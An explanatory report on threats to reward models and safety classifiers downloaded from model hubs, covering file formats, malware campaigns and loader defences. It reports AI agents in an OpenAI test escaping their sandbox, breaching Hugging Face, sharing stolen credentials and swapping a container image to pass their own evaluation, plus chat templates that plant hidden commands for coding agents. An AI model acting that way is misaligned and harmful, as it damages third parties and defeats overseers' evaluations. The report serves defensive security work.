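# Tampered reward models and safety classifiers: threats from distributed model files, and the defences against them

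## Reward models, classifiers and the files they come in

A reward model is a neural network that gives numerical scores to another model's answers. Developers use these scores to train language models. The model being trained (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A safety classifier labels text as allowed or not allowed, an AI judge is a language model instructed to grade other models' answers, and a rule-based grader is an ordinary program that checks an answer against a known result. Like reward models, these are oversight components, meaning that their output helps determine what another model learns, which data it sees or whether it reaches the public.

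Many teams download these components instead of building them, usually from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish a model. The download, called an artifact, contains the network's learned numbers (its weights), along with settings, text-processing rules and often program code. An artifact can carry code that attacks the computer of whoever loads it. It can also work as advertised except that someone has deliberately made some of its scores wrong.

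### Where each component sits in training

Developers usually build a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, and post-training shapes how it answers people. Before training, a developer can run a safety classifier over the documents and drop those it labels harmful. After release, the developer can place a classifier between the user and the model to block dangerous requests or replies.

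Reward models are mainly used in post-training, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores, because no group of people could read all the answers involved. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists two further uses: filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers to one question and the user receives only the highest-scoring one.

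An AI judge also grades answers, but it replies in text. Its prompt typically contains grading instructions, a question and two answers, and its reply gives a short explanation and a verdict for one answer or a tie. According to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many developers began to create preference data with judges instead of reward models, although judges tended to score lower than reward models in tests of grading. By June 2025 the gap between the best reward model and the best judge was small. In tests by Malik and colleagues, they scored 84.1 and 82.1 out of 100, respectively.

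Where a program can check the answer, developers often need neither a reward model nor a classifier. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on post-training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and uses almost no compute, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the policy can find. The makers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 graded programming answers by running test cases, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), and a later reproduction used two rule-based rewards, one for format and one for correctness. Even so, the DeepSeek team brought back preference learning in the final stages to improve the model's language. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that rules are also hard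 to write for some mathematics, such as proofs and answers with many equivalent written forms.

Learned scorers therefore remain in the pipeline. Tampering is harder to find in them than in a rule-based grader, because nobody can read several billion weights line by line the way a careful reader can read the grader's rules.

### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models learn from pairs. For each prompt, the training data hold two answers, and a person or an automatic process has marked one of them as better. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these choices to scores. It gives each item a hidden strength p, always positive, and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). A network's raw output can be negative, so practitioners write p = e^r and let the network produce r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r₁) then gives

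P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a three-point lead gives about 0.95. The developer trains the network to lower the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. This quantity is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far higher than the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected answer's score rises above the chosen one's.

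The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. Scaling the scores does change the probabilities. For example, doubling every score increases a difference of three to six and raises the corresponding probability from 0.95 to more than 0.99.

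Choosing the better of two answers requires only the difference between their scores, so the free choice of level does not affect it. The level does matter to a developer who discards every document below a fixed score. A uniform shift in the scores would change which documents are discarded, and no test based on comparing pairs could detect the shift.

In *InternLM2 Technical Report*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) directly constrained the level of the reward scores used for InternLM2, a family of openly published Chinese and English language models. They added a penalty of −(log(x + 5) + log(5 − x)) for each score x, which rises without limit as x approaches −5 or 5 and so keeps the scores between those values. They wanted to avoid having to change the reinforcement learning settings for reward models with different score ranges. They also reduced the weight of easy examples. Under their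 formula, a pair that the model already ranks correctly with probability 0.95 counts for a hundredth of its ordinary weight.

### One reward model, file by file

The reward model from that project, InternLM2-7B-Reward, is a useful example because its publisher, InternLM, has documented both the training and the files. InternLM trained it on more than 2.4 million preference pairs, some from human annotators and some from AI, and used it in the RLHF training of its own chat model. The team started with a language model that already followed instructions and replaced its output layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with a small layer that has a single output, often called the head.

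The table shows what InternLM's repository contained in April 2025, leaving aside the documentation and test results.

| Part | Files | What it controls in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Eight files, about 14.7 GB in all, and an index | The 7.36 billion numbers with which the network computes the score |
| Configuration | One file of 814 bytes | The shape of the network, the code that loads it, and the special token at which the code reads the score |
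| Tokenizer | A vocabulary of 1.48 MB and two small settings files | How text becomes a sequence of numbers |
| Chat template | No file of its own; it comes with the tokenizer | The exact text that the network receives |
| Code | Four Python files, about 117 kB in all | The order of the steps, and which number comes back as the score |

In the demonstration on the model card, a user says hello and asks the model's name. An answer that gives a name and offers help scores 0.77, while "I have no idea" scores −2.22. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference of 2.99 corresponds to a predicted probability of about 95% that a person would prefer the friendly answer.

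InternLM's published code for POLAR-1.8B, a sibling reward model that uses a class of the same name, shows how such a score is computed. First, the chat template, a small program, turns the list of messages into one string, with markers showing where each message begins and who wrote it. The network receives only this string, so a template that dropped or added a sentence would change the score even if the weights were intact.

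InternLM's training method relies on surrounding text affecting the reward model's score. Cai and colleagues trained the model with different system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for different kinds of data. During reinforcement learning, they put the matching prompt before each conversation to steer the score towards the preferences for that kind of data.

The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The network was trained with this numbering, so swapping two vocabulary entries would in effect feed it a different text. Next, the code adds a special reward token, whose number is set in the configuration, to the end of the sequence unless one is already there.

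The network's head then produces one number for every position in the sequence, and the code keeps only the number at the final token. A small correction that a user, lodrick-the-lafted, proposed for the InternLM2 reward code shows that it does the same. Because such code both prepares the input and returns the result, the training program has to accept whatever number it returns, whether or not the weights produced it.

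A safety classifier can have almost the same structure as a reward model. The Python file for POLAR-1.8B also defines a general text classifier, whose head has one output per label, while the reward model's head has a single output. Hugging Face lists InternLM2-7B-Reward under text classification. Most of what is true of a reward model's files is therefore also true of the files for this kind of classifier.

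The weights of InternLM2-7B-Reward are in safetensors, a format that stores only arrays of numbers and their descriptions. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends it over pickle, Python's general format for saved objects, which can call functions while a file is being loaded. But safetensors covers only the weights. To load the tokenizer and the network as the model's card describes, the user must switch on an option that lets the Transformers library run Python files from the repository. The option is off by default, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* says it should be used only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read.

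That code can change while the weights stay the same. In April 2025 the weight files were nine months old, but a contributor had edited the main Python file 22 days earlier. Judging by its short description, the edit was probably routine maintenance, but a user who always loaded the latest version would have run different code in the spring than in the winter, under the same model name.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from the Chinese developer Qwen, is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and not just the whole. Its repository has the same build as InternLM's: four safetensors files, a 74.7 kB Python file that defines the network, and a tag that indicates custom code. The manual for SGLang, a program that runs models on servers, states on its *Reward Models* page that some reward models may require permission to run code from the repository.

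Whether a model needs permission to run code from its repository depends on the serving software as well as the model. InternLM's *POLAR 7B* includes the permission in its launch command for SGLang, but SGLang's own sample command for a larger scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, omits it. A serving tool doesn't need the repository's code for the network if its developers have written their own version. The tokenizer may still need that code. In LMDeploy's *Reward Models*, from the manual for another serving tool, the example for InternLM2's reward models grants the permission when it loads the tokenizer.

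### Two harms and four kinds of attacker

First, a bundle like this can run hostile code on the machine that loads it. A reward model is often loaded on a training server, which may hold private data, passwords for other systems and the policy itself. The Hugging Face hub scans uploaded files for malware, but Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* still advises users to review the code and its author before they run anything.

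The second harm is that an attacker can make the model give wrong verdicts of the attacker's choosing. A reward model might give high scores to answers that favour a certain company, or a safety classifier might pass one kind of forbidden text. When an attacker achieves this without running hostile code on the user's machine, the change is called silent tampering. It doesn't cause a crash, and malware scanners can't detect it because there is no hostile code.

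Ordinary mistakes help hide such tampering. InternLM reports that the 7B model scored 86.6 on RewardBench, an older test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers, but only 66.7 on the subset of difficult chat questions, where guessing would score 50. If an untampered model fails on a third of the hard cases, a few planted failures would be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones and would barely change the average score.

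Training may not expose altered weights. In the reinforcement learning that Cai and colleagues describe, the reward model stayed frozen while the policy learned from about 200,000 queries. The team also copied the reward model's weights, except for the head, into the critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Any alterations to those weights would have been copied too. But the team revised the reward model over three rounds with new comparisons, which gave them a chance to catch faults that led to visibly odd answers.

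Hostile code on a training server can rewrite scores as easily as it can steal files, so a user who fails to keep such code out cannot rule out tampered scores. Keeping it out is not enough, however, because a bundle with no executable code can still contain altered weights.

Four kinds of attacker could cause either harm. An impersonator has no access to the real publisher and uploads a bundle under a name that resembles a trusted one, hoping users will confuse the two. This may be easier with reward models than with famous chat models, because users have reason to look beyond the best-known names. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models and found that a policy can end up much worse if its reward model descends from a different model family, so simply picking the top scorer from a ranking is poor practice.

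An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can put altered files in the real repository, where they look like an ordinary update, and so doesn't need to use a similar name. An attacker who breaks into the hub itself could replace files without any publisher's password, and perhaps also alter the records that would show the change.

The publisher can also be the attacker, or can employ one. Hugging Face urges users to fix the exact version they load, in case the author later adds "malicious new lines" to the code. This protects users from anything a publisher or an account thief uploads afterwards, but not from a fault already present in the chosen version. Hugging Face also advises users to read the code, but this does not expose faults in the weights. If the publisher trained the fault into the model from the start, no earlier clean copy exists for the user to compare it with.

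## How false or altered models reach their users

### Copies under a borrowed name

Impersonation requires the least access of any route to users. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that posed as Privacy Filter, a classifier from OpenAI. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository's model card was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including the link to the real documentation. The one difference was that it told visitors to download the repository and run a script from it.

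The script began with decoy code that printed fake training output to make it look like an ordinary loader. It then fetched a command from a public web page and secretly ran it. Because the command was stored on that page, the attacker could change the malware at any time without editing any files on the hub. On Windows, the final stage was a program that collected saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and login details for other servers. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently. Most training servers run Linux, so the malware mainly threatened developers' own computers, though these often store credentials for those servers.

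In under 18 hours the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation, such as a first and last name followed by digits. A cautious user might have checked the download count before trusting the repository, but the count was probably part of the deception. The number of people who ran the script is unknown.

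Some of the suspicious accounts also followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical loader on 24 April. Most of these repositories used the names of well-known open models, including Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the false Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

By November an AI agent was doing much of an impersonator's work. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the software company JFrog. On 24 November a new account published what it called a tuned version of Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. The files contained a credential-stealing program. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had built it and sent that machine's secrets to a Hugging Face repository. The leaked data included a database password and a task list.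 JFrog concluded from the data, with high confidence, that the builder was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking that was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but could not identify the person directing it.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second lure named after a Mistral model. This one contained no weights, so a scanner that looks for hostile pickle files had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code searched for folders and database settings that seem to belong to one model-serving platform, which suggests that the attack targeted that platform.

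Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Nine were malformed test repositories that the agent had used to probe a tokenizer loader, and two, judging by their names, were for storing stolen data, so most of the 13 were not lures.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that this happened during an internal test of hacking ability, for which the company had reduced the models' usual refusals. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in a package server, inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions, and tried to steal them.

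Hugging Face's servers automatically open and process the datasets that users upload. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) traced an intrusion to a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses, one in the code for loading datasets and one in the handling of a dataset's configuration. The company described both as ways to run code on the server.

Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July and gave a different account of the first weakness. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the first route only made the server return the contents of its own files, including passwords and access tokens, and the second ran the agents' code. Hugging Face had therefore run into the same problem its users face with model repositories: files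 that look like data can make the program that opens them do something unintended.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dated from 9 to 13 July, many of them on other companies' systems. The activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which tracks later corrections to both companies' statements.

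In that time, according to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's computing clusters. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one object that held 136 keys.

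The agents reached a much narrower range of customer content. Hugging Face identified five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. The agents also read records of search queries on the dataset server.

People who download models mainly need to know what the intruders could change. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, confirms that a compromised application gave the agents permission to change Hugging Face's source code and to propose changes for approval. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches or changes to its automated workflows.

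According to OpenAI's later report, the agents modified a private source repository, opened a draft proposal and triggered the automated build system, which ran a small program that sent a signal over the network. Nobody merged or released the change. The two accounts conflict unless Hugging Face's finding covers only changes that were released, which is how *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* words it.

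Hugging Face's first disclosure reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (small applications that users host on the site). The later summary says that, apart from the five datasets, the intrusion affected no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. The evidence is strong for Hugging Face's own software, because the company compared its published packages and container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run) with the digests it expected. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes it. But noze's summary mentions no similar check of the models that users had uploaded.

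The finding is also more believable because the agents were apparently looking for answers to a test, and altering someone's reward model would not have supplied any. This reasoning would not apply to an intruder with other aims. It is unclear from these accounts whether the agents had enough access to replace a model's files, and noze pointed out at the time that no outside party had published an independent analysis.

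### Exposed credentials and abandoned names

Taking over an account can be easy because some users leave their credentials in public. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub, then posted the credentials on an improvised message board where other agents could get them. In May, agents in an unrelated experiment had found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository.

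In these cases the agents could act on the hub as other people. OpenAI does not report that they used the 14 accounts to alter an existing model. But on another service, which the company calls Organization 1, an agent used a user's exposed credentials to add a new tag to an existing repository. A tag is the readable name by which people request a particular container image. Visitors would have had little reason to suspect that someone other than the repository's owner had added it.

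Credentials can also leak from the hub itself. In 2024 Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored in Spaces (Gülen, 2024, *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*). Such secrets can include the credentials an application uses to log in to other services, so one intrusion could give an attacker access to many accounts. Anything the attacker then uploaded would appear under the publishers' real names.

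If an organisation gives up a name on the hub, an attacker may be able to register it without stealing any credential, and any program that still points to the old name could then download the attacker's files. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) includes both leaked tokens and abandoned names in its account of how an attacker could exploit trust in a respected publisher, but that account does not describe a victim of name reuse. Research code seems especially exposed, because a training script published with a paper may still name the same reward model long after the researchers have moved to another institution.

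### Publishers who arm a model later

In November 2026, a campaign called Mir2k changed models it had already published, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). The campaign used GGUF, a format that packs a model's weights, settings and chat template into one file and is popular for running language models on personal computers.

Mir2k uploaded two models whose refusals had supposedly been removed. Each file contained a Windows remote-control program, placed after the end of the model's data, where the software that loads the model never reads. The hidden program did nothing by itself. On 26 November, days after the upload, the attacker rewrote both chat templates so that the models would begin their answers with a command for the user to run. Running it would have unpacked and started the hidden program.

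A user who had pinned the version before 26 November would have kept the old template, which contained no request, but the malware would still have been on their disk.

The other campaign Düzgün found targeted coding agents, AI systems permitted to run commands on a computer. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a false instruction, hidden from the user in the chat window, to download and run a script. Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and Düzgün presents these two campaigns as real attacks using that method.

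Neither campaign is known to have involved a reward model or a safety classifier, although Düzgün notes that altered templates would also work in other model formats.

### How often scans find malicious models

Düzgün's cases came from a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Zhao and colleagues made an earlier measurement with MalHug, a detection system they built. They ran it for more than three months with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, on Ant's copy of Hugging Face.

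| | MalHug, 2024 | Düzgün's scan, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | More than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets | 3,273,389 model repositories |
| What the tool detects | Hostile code in dataset loading scripts, in pickle and related formats, and in some Keras models | Hostile chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files |
| Malicious items found | 91 models and 9 dataset scripts | 5 models |
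| Share of models | About 1 in 7,700 | About 1 in 655,000 |

The second rate is about 85 times lower than the first, but this is not evidence that the hub has become safer, because the two projects looked for different things. Zhao and colleagues classed GGUF as a format with no known way to inject code, and MalHug did not search it. They were right in that opening one of Mir2k's files does not start the malware, since the user has to run the command. Düzgün's tool is built for GGUF files, so its count can't be used to estimate how common malicious pickle files or malicious custom loading code are.

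Düzgün scanned the hub on 26 November, two days after Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories built by the ARTEX agent and more than six months after it had removed the false Privacy Filter. A scan on a single day misses whatever the hub has already taken down, and both of those cases lasted only hours. The 2026 figure also rests on the work of one researcher using a self-published tool.

Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of the five models by 27 November. Düzgün notes that the hub counts downloads, not people, so there may have been fewer victims than the article's title implies. Some people who downloaded a file may never have opened it, and a Windows-only attack like Mir2k's would not have affected users of other systems.

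Even a small share of malicious repositories can matter if one of them attracts enough attention. The false Privacy Filter was one repository among millions, but it topped the hub's trending list for part of a day. Most repositories have few users, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to the risk of a particular download.

### Tampering with rewards and tests

There appears to be no public case of anyone altering a reward model to distort a real training run. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because MalHug and Düzgün's tool were not built to find silent changes to weights, and HiddenLayer and JFrog identified their cases through programs that stole credentials.

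Motive may explain part of the absence. Stolen passwords and wallets have immediate value, while an altered reward model is useful to an attacker only if somebody trains with it and the resulting policy does something the attacker wants. The attack also takes more patience, and the attacker may find it hard to tell from outside whether it worked. But an attacker targeting a specific developer might accept both drawbacks, and the second ARTEX lure suggests that some malicious models are already aimed at one kind of installation.

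The nearest documented case concerns a test rather than a reward, and occurred inside OpenAI's network. It was part of the same series of evaluations as the Hugging Face breach but separate from that breach. OpenAI's research systems fetched software through Artifactory, a server that keeps local copies of packages and container images so that machines do not have to contact the internet each time. From 9 July, an agent under evaluation tried to replace one of those copies.

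Related agents first placed their own container image in the Organization 1 account whose credentials they had found exposed. The agent then exploited a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory handled requests, causing the server to fetch the agents' image but store it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Any machine that later requested the trusted image could have received the false one.

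The evaluation required the agent to break into a target container. If the target had started from the substituted image, the agent could have run any command on it and completed the task without finding the intended flaw. The test would then have overstated the agent's hacking ability, even though no grader or scoring rule had changed. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution succeeded and found no evidence that any other job downloaded or ran the image.

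A reward model can reach a training server through the same kind of local store. A user could then request the right model by the right name and receive another one, even if neither the publisher's account nor the hub had been compromised. In the OpenAI case, the model under test tampered with its own test materials, which makes it a kind of attacker that lists of outside impersonators, thieves and dishonest publishers leave out.

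## Model files that run code when they are opened

The harm a false or altered model can do when a user opens it depends largely on its file format. Some formats store only numbers, while others also store instructions that the loading program runs before the model scores any answers.

### How a pickle file works

Pickle comes with Python, the language of most machine-learning software. It can save almost any Python object to a file and rebuild it later. A trained model has many parts, some of which belong to classes (kinds of object) that only one library defines. Pickle can't have built-in support for every such class, so it stores instructions for making the object.

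The recipe is a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. The machine keeps a pile of values, called a stack, and the instructions add, combine or remove values there. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction. Most of them make something simple, such as a number, a piece of text or a list. A few import a Python function or class by name, or call a function with values from the stack and put the result back. When the sequence ends, the object on top of the stack is the loaded model.

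Legitimate models need these function calls. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a programmer can have pickle rebuild a class's objects by calling a chosen function with chosen arguments. For example, a class that represents an array of weights might use a function that reads the numbers from disk. Pickle writes the function's name and arguments into the file, and the loader on the next computer makes the call.

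A pickle file can name any function that Python can import, including those that run operating-system commands, and the ordinary loader calls it without checking whether it has anything to do with the model. Loading a pickle file therefore means running a program written by whoever made the file, with all the permissions of the person who loads it. Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011.

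A hostile file can still contain a working model. The hostile code may take only a moment to run before the loader returns the expected object, so the user sees nothing wrong. An attacker can also delay the harm by replacing one of the model's functions, so that the hostile code runs only when someone uses the model. In a reward model, it would run when the training program computes the first score.

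PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, saves models with pickle by default. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes the saved file as a ZIP archive in which one pickle file represents the object and separate files hold the raw numbers. The dangerous pickle file may therefore be a tiny fraction of a many-gigabyte archive, and a tool can inspect it without reading those numbers.

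### Which formats hold instructions

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, Politecnico di Milano, 2025) compares the formats of five popular libraries by whether each stores code or a description of the model, and whether one file is enough to restore the whole model. The table applies the same two tests to the formats that matter most here.

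| Format | What the file holds | Can it carry instructions? | Does the file alone restore the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, full model | A recipe for rebuilding a Python object | Yes, calls to any Python function | Usually, but a custom class needs its own code |
| Keras | A description of the network, and its weights | Yes, some layers can contain Python code | Usually |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations, and the weights | Yes, the graph is itself a program | Yes |
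| ONNX | A graph built from a limited set of operators, and the weights | Only the permitted operators | Yes, for running the model |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and a chat template | No Python code, but the template is a small program | Only if the software already knows the network's design |
| Safetensors | Arrays of numbers and their descriptions | No | No |

A TensorFlow SavedModel file can be dangerous without containing any Python. Its graph lists the operations TensorFlow should perform, and some of the available operations read files or use the network. An attacker can add these to the graph so that they run while the model is answering a question. TensorFlow's developers describe the format as insecure for models from untrusted sources.

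ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, has a narrower set of operators, which makes it hard for a file to run arbitrary code. It is also less flexible, because the file doesn't preserve the original object and many models from scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, can't be converted. Kellas and colleagues note that attackers could abuse some operations in both SavedModel and ONNX, but they knew of no real attack that had done so.

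They also knew of no dangerous operations in GGUF. The later Mir2k campaign is consistent with that, because it still needed the user to run a command.

A format that can restore any model from one file generally has to be able to describe unusual behaviour, which gives an attacker more opportunities. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, avoids this problem because all its models have the same basic structure. The library already contains the code, so the file only needs to hold data. The same is true of a reward model whose design the loading software already includes. Even so, XGBoost's developers recommend pickle when several people need to continue training a model with its original settings.

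### Safetensors and its audit

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that the company wanted a way to share weights without allowing arbitrary code to execute. A file begins with a header in JSON, a common text format for structured data, which gives the name, shape and position of each array. The numbers in the arrays come after the header. The loader has no functions to look up or call, so it only has to put the numbers in the right places.

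Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI ordered an outside audit of safetensors before they made it their default. Two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the library for a week in March 2023. They reported ten findings, none of high severity: three were medium, three low, three informational and one undetermined.

The title of EleutherAI's announcement, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, is more positive than the audit itself. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) wrote in the summary of *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* that they had found "significant flaws" that could affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Both can be true if "safe" means that opening a safetensors file doesn't run code. Only one of the ten findings was about running arbitrary code,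 and it concerned a separate utility that converts PyTorch files to safetensors.

That finding still matters for anyone with an old pickle file. A converter normally has to load the original file, so a hostile file can run its code on the machine during the conversion. Users converting a suspicious model need to do it on an isolated machine, or have someone else do it and accept the risk. The new file will contain no executable code, but it will keep any altered weights.

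The library also did not check that the arrays filled the file exactly, so an attacker could append data without making the file invalid. Dahlgren and colleagues warned that a file could be valid in two formats at once, and that two programs might then read it as two different models. In principle, a team could test one reward model and train with another, even though both programs had opened the same file with the same digest.

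Ambiguities in JSON created a similar risk. If a header listed the same name twice, Hugging Face's library rejected the file, but other JSON readers usually accept duplicates and handle them in different ways. The library accepted weights that were infinite or NaN ("not a number"), which could presumably lead to meaningless scores.

Dahlgren and colleagues rated the library's memory safety as strong and its handling of input data as weak. They advised Hugging Face to document the format fully, add an identifying mark and a version number, and eventually replace JSON with a custom binary header. Trail of Bits reviewed the fixes in April, before delivering the final report on 3 May. Hugging Face's 2026 description still includes JSON, so the company had apparently not replaced it.

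On 8 April 2026 safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts PyTorch. The Linux Foundation's press release, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), credits safetensors with preventing arbitrary code execution. This is a fair description of the weight file, but it does not cover the custom Python code that some safetensors models also need.

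### How common pickle still is

Pickle remained common after a safer format became available. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained at least one pickle model. Repositories with pickle models received more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, including more than 400 million for repositories that offered no other format.

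The download figures don't show how many people opened a pickle file. Most of the downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and many users may have loaded only the safer version. Publishers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model, so that older software still works. Kellas and colleagues point out that this file remains a risk to anyone who loads it.

Large language models are now mostly distributed in formats other than pickle, but fine-tuned versions can still include pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. Ohayon and colleagues add that Transformers, Hugging Face's main library, creates such files automatically. Many reward models are fine-tuned language models, so their repositories may contain the same kind of file, although computing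 a score doesn't require opening it.

Newer figures suggest that pickle is not disappearing quickly. Ohayon and colleagues report that in two recent quarters users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files and about 900,000 safetensors files to Hugging Face. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier share of repositories, because one large model may be split across many safetensors files and one training run may produce many pickle files.

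### PyTorch's weights-only mode

A restricted loader reads pickle files but permits only the functions and classes on an approved list. PyTorch has included one, called weights-only mode, since version 1.13 in November 2022, and has used it by default since version 2.6. It is meant for files that contain a model's arrays of numbers and a few simple containers, while the network's code is supplied separately.

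Comments in PyTorch's source code describe a short list of what the loader allows: arrays and number types, the functions that rebuild arrays, and two standard Python containers. When an instruction in the file refers to a function, the loader looks up the name in this list and doesn't import anything new. If the name is missing, loading stops with an error. The loader also limits which objects the file can modify after creating them.

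In April 2025 a serious flaw in the mode became public. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, a file could run commands on the user's machine even with the mode switched on. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. The mode was not yet the default in the affected versions, so the people relying on it had generally chosen it as a precaution. The person who reported the flaw wrote in OSV's *PyTorch* that users had turned to the mode for protection because PyTorch's documentation treated it as safe.

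Another flaw followed in January 2026. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a crafted file loaded in weights-only mode could corrupt memory and might then run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. Its current documentation says that memory corruption may still be possible, and that the mode does not stop a file from crashing the program or using up the machine's resources.

Fixes take time to reach users who get PyTorch through their operating system. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, from two releases of that Linux system, as vulnerable. Version 1.13.1 also predates the version that made the safer loading mode the default, so its users have to switch it on themselves.

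Weights-only mode is still useful despite both flaws, because an attacker needs an unpatched bug to get past the restricted loader, whereas ordinary pickle loading allows a file to run any function by design. But the mode offers less protection than safetensors, although Bandit's *B614*, part of the manual for a tool that checks Python code, presents them together as "two safe alternatives". PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* describes safetensors as the safest and most restricted format, and recommends running untrusted models in an isolated environment such as a virtual machine.

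The mode also rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues were able to download and analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle. In 219 (15.4%), at least one model used a function not on PyTorch's list. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month. Only 36 functions and classes caused all the rejections, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy.

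When a harmless file fails to load, the user can switch the mode off or add the missing function to the list. PyTorch's error message describes both options, with a warning to use them only for files from a trusted source. Some libraries make this choice for their users. Flair, a text-analysis library, switches the mode off because its own models would not load otherwise. One of those models, which finds names in English text, has been downloaded more than a million times.

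### PickleBall and lists made for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to avoid this choice between a fixed list and no protection. It makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library, assuming that a harmless model needs only those its own library uses to rebuild it.

PickleBall first reads the library's source code without running it, starting from the class of the model the user wants to load. If that class has its own rebuilding function, PickleBall permits files to call it and then examines the types of its arguments. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its parts. It repeats this for each new class it finds until none are left.

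The result is two lists, one of items that a file may import and one of items that it may call. Across the 16 libraries in the team's tests, the lists permitted 767 to 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls. A modified version of Python's pickle loader enforces both lists when the user opens a model.

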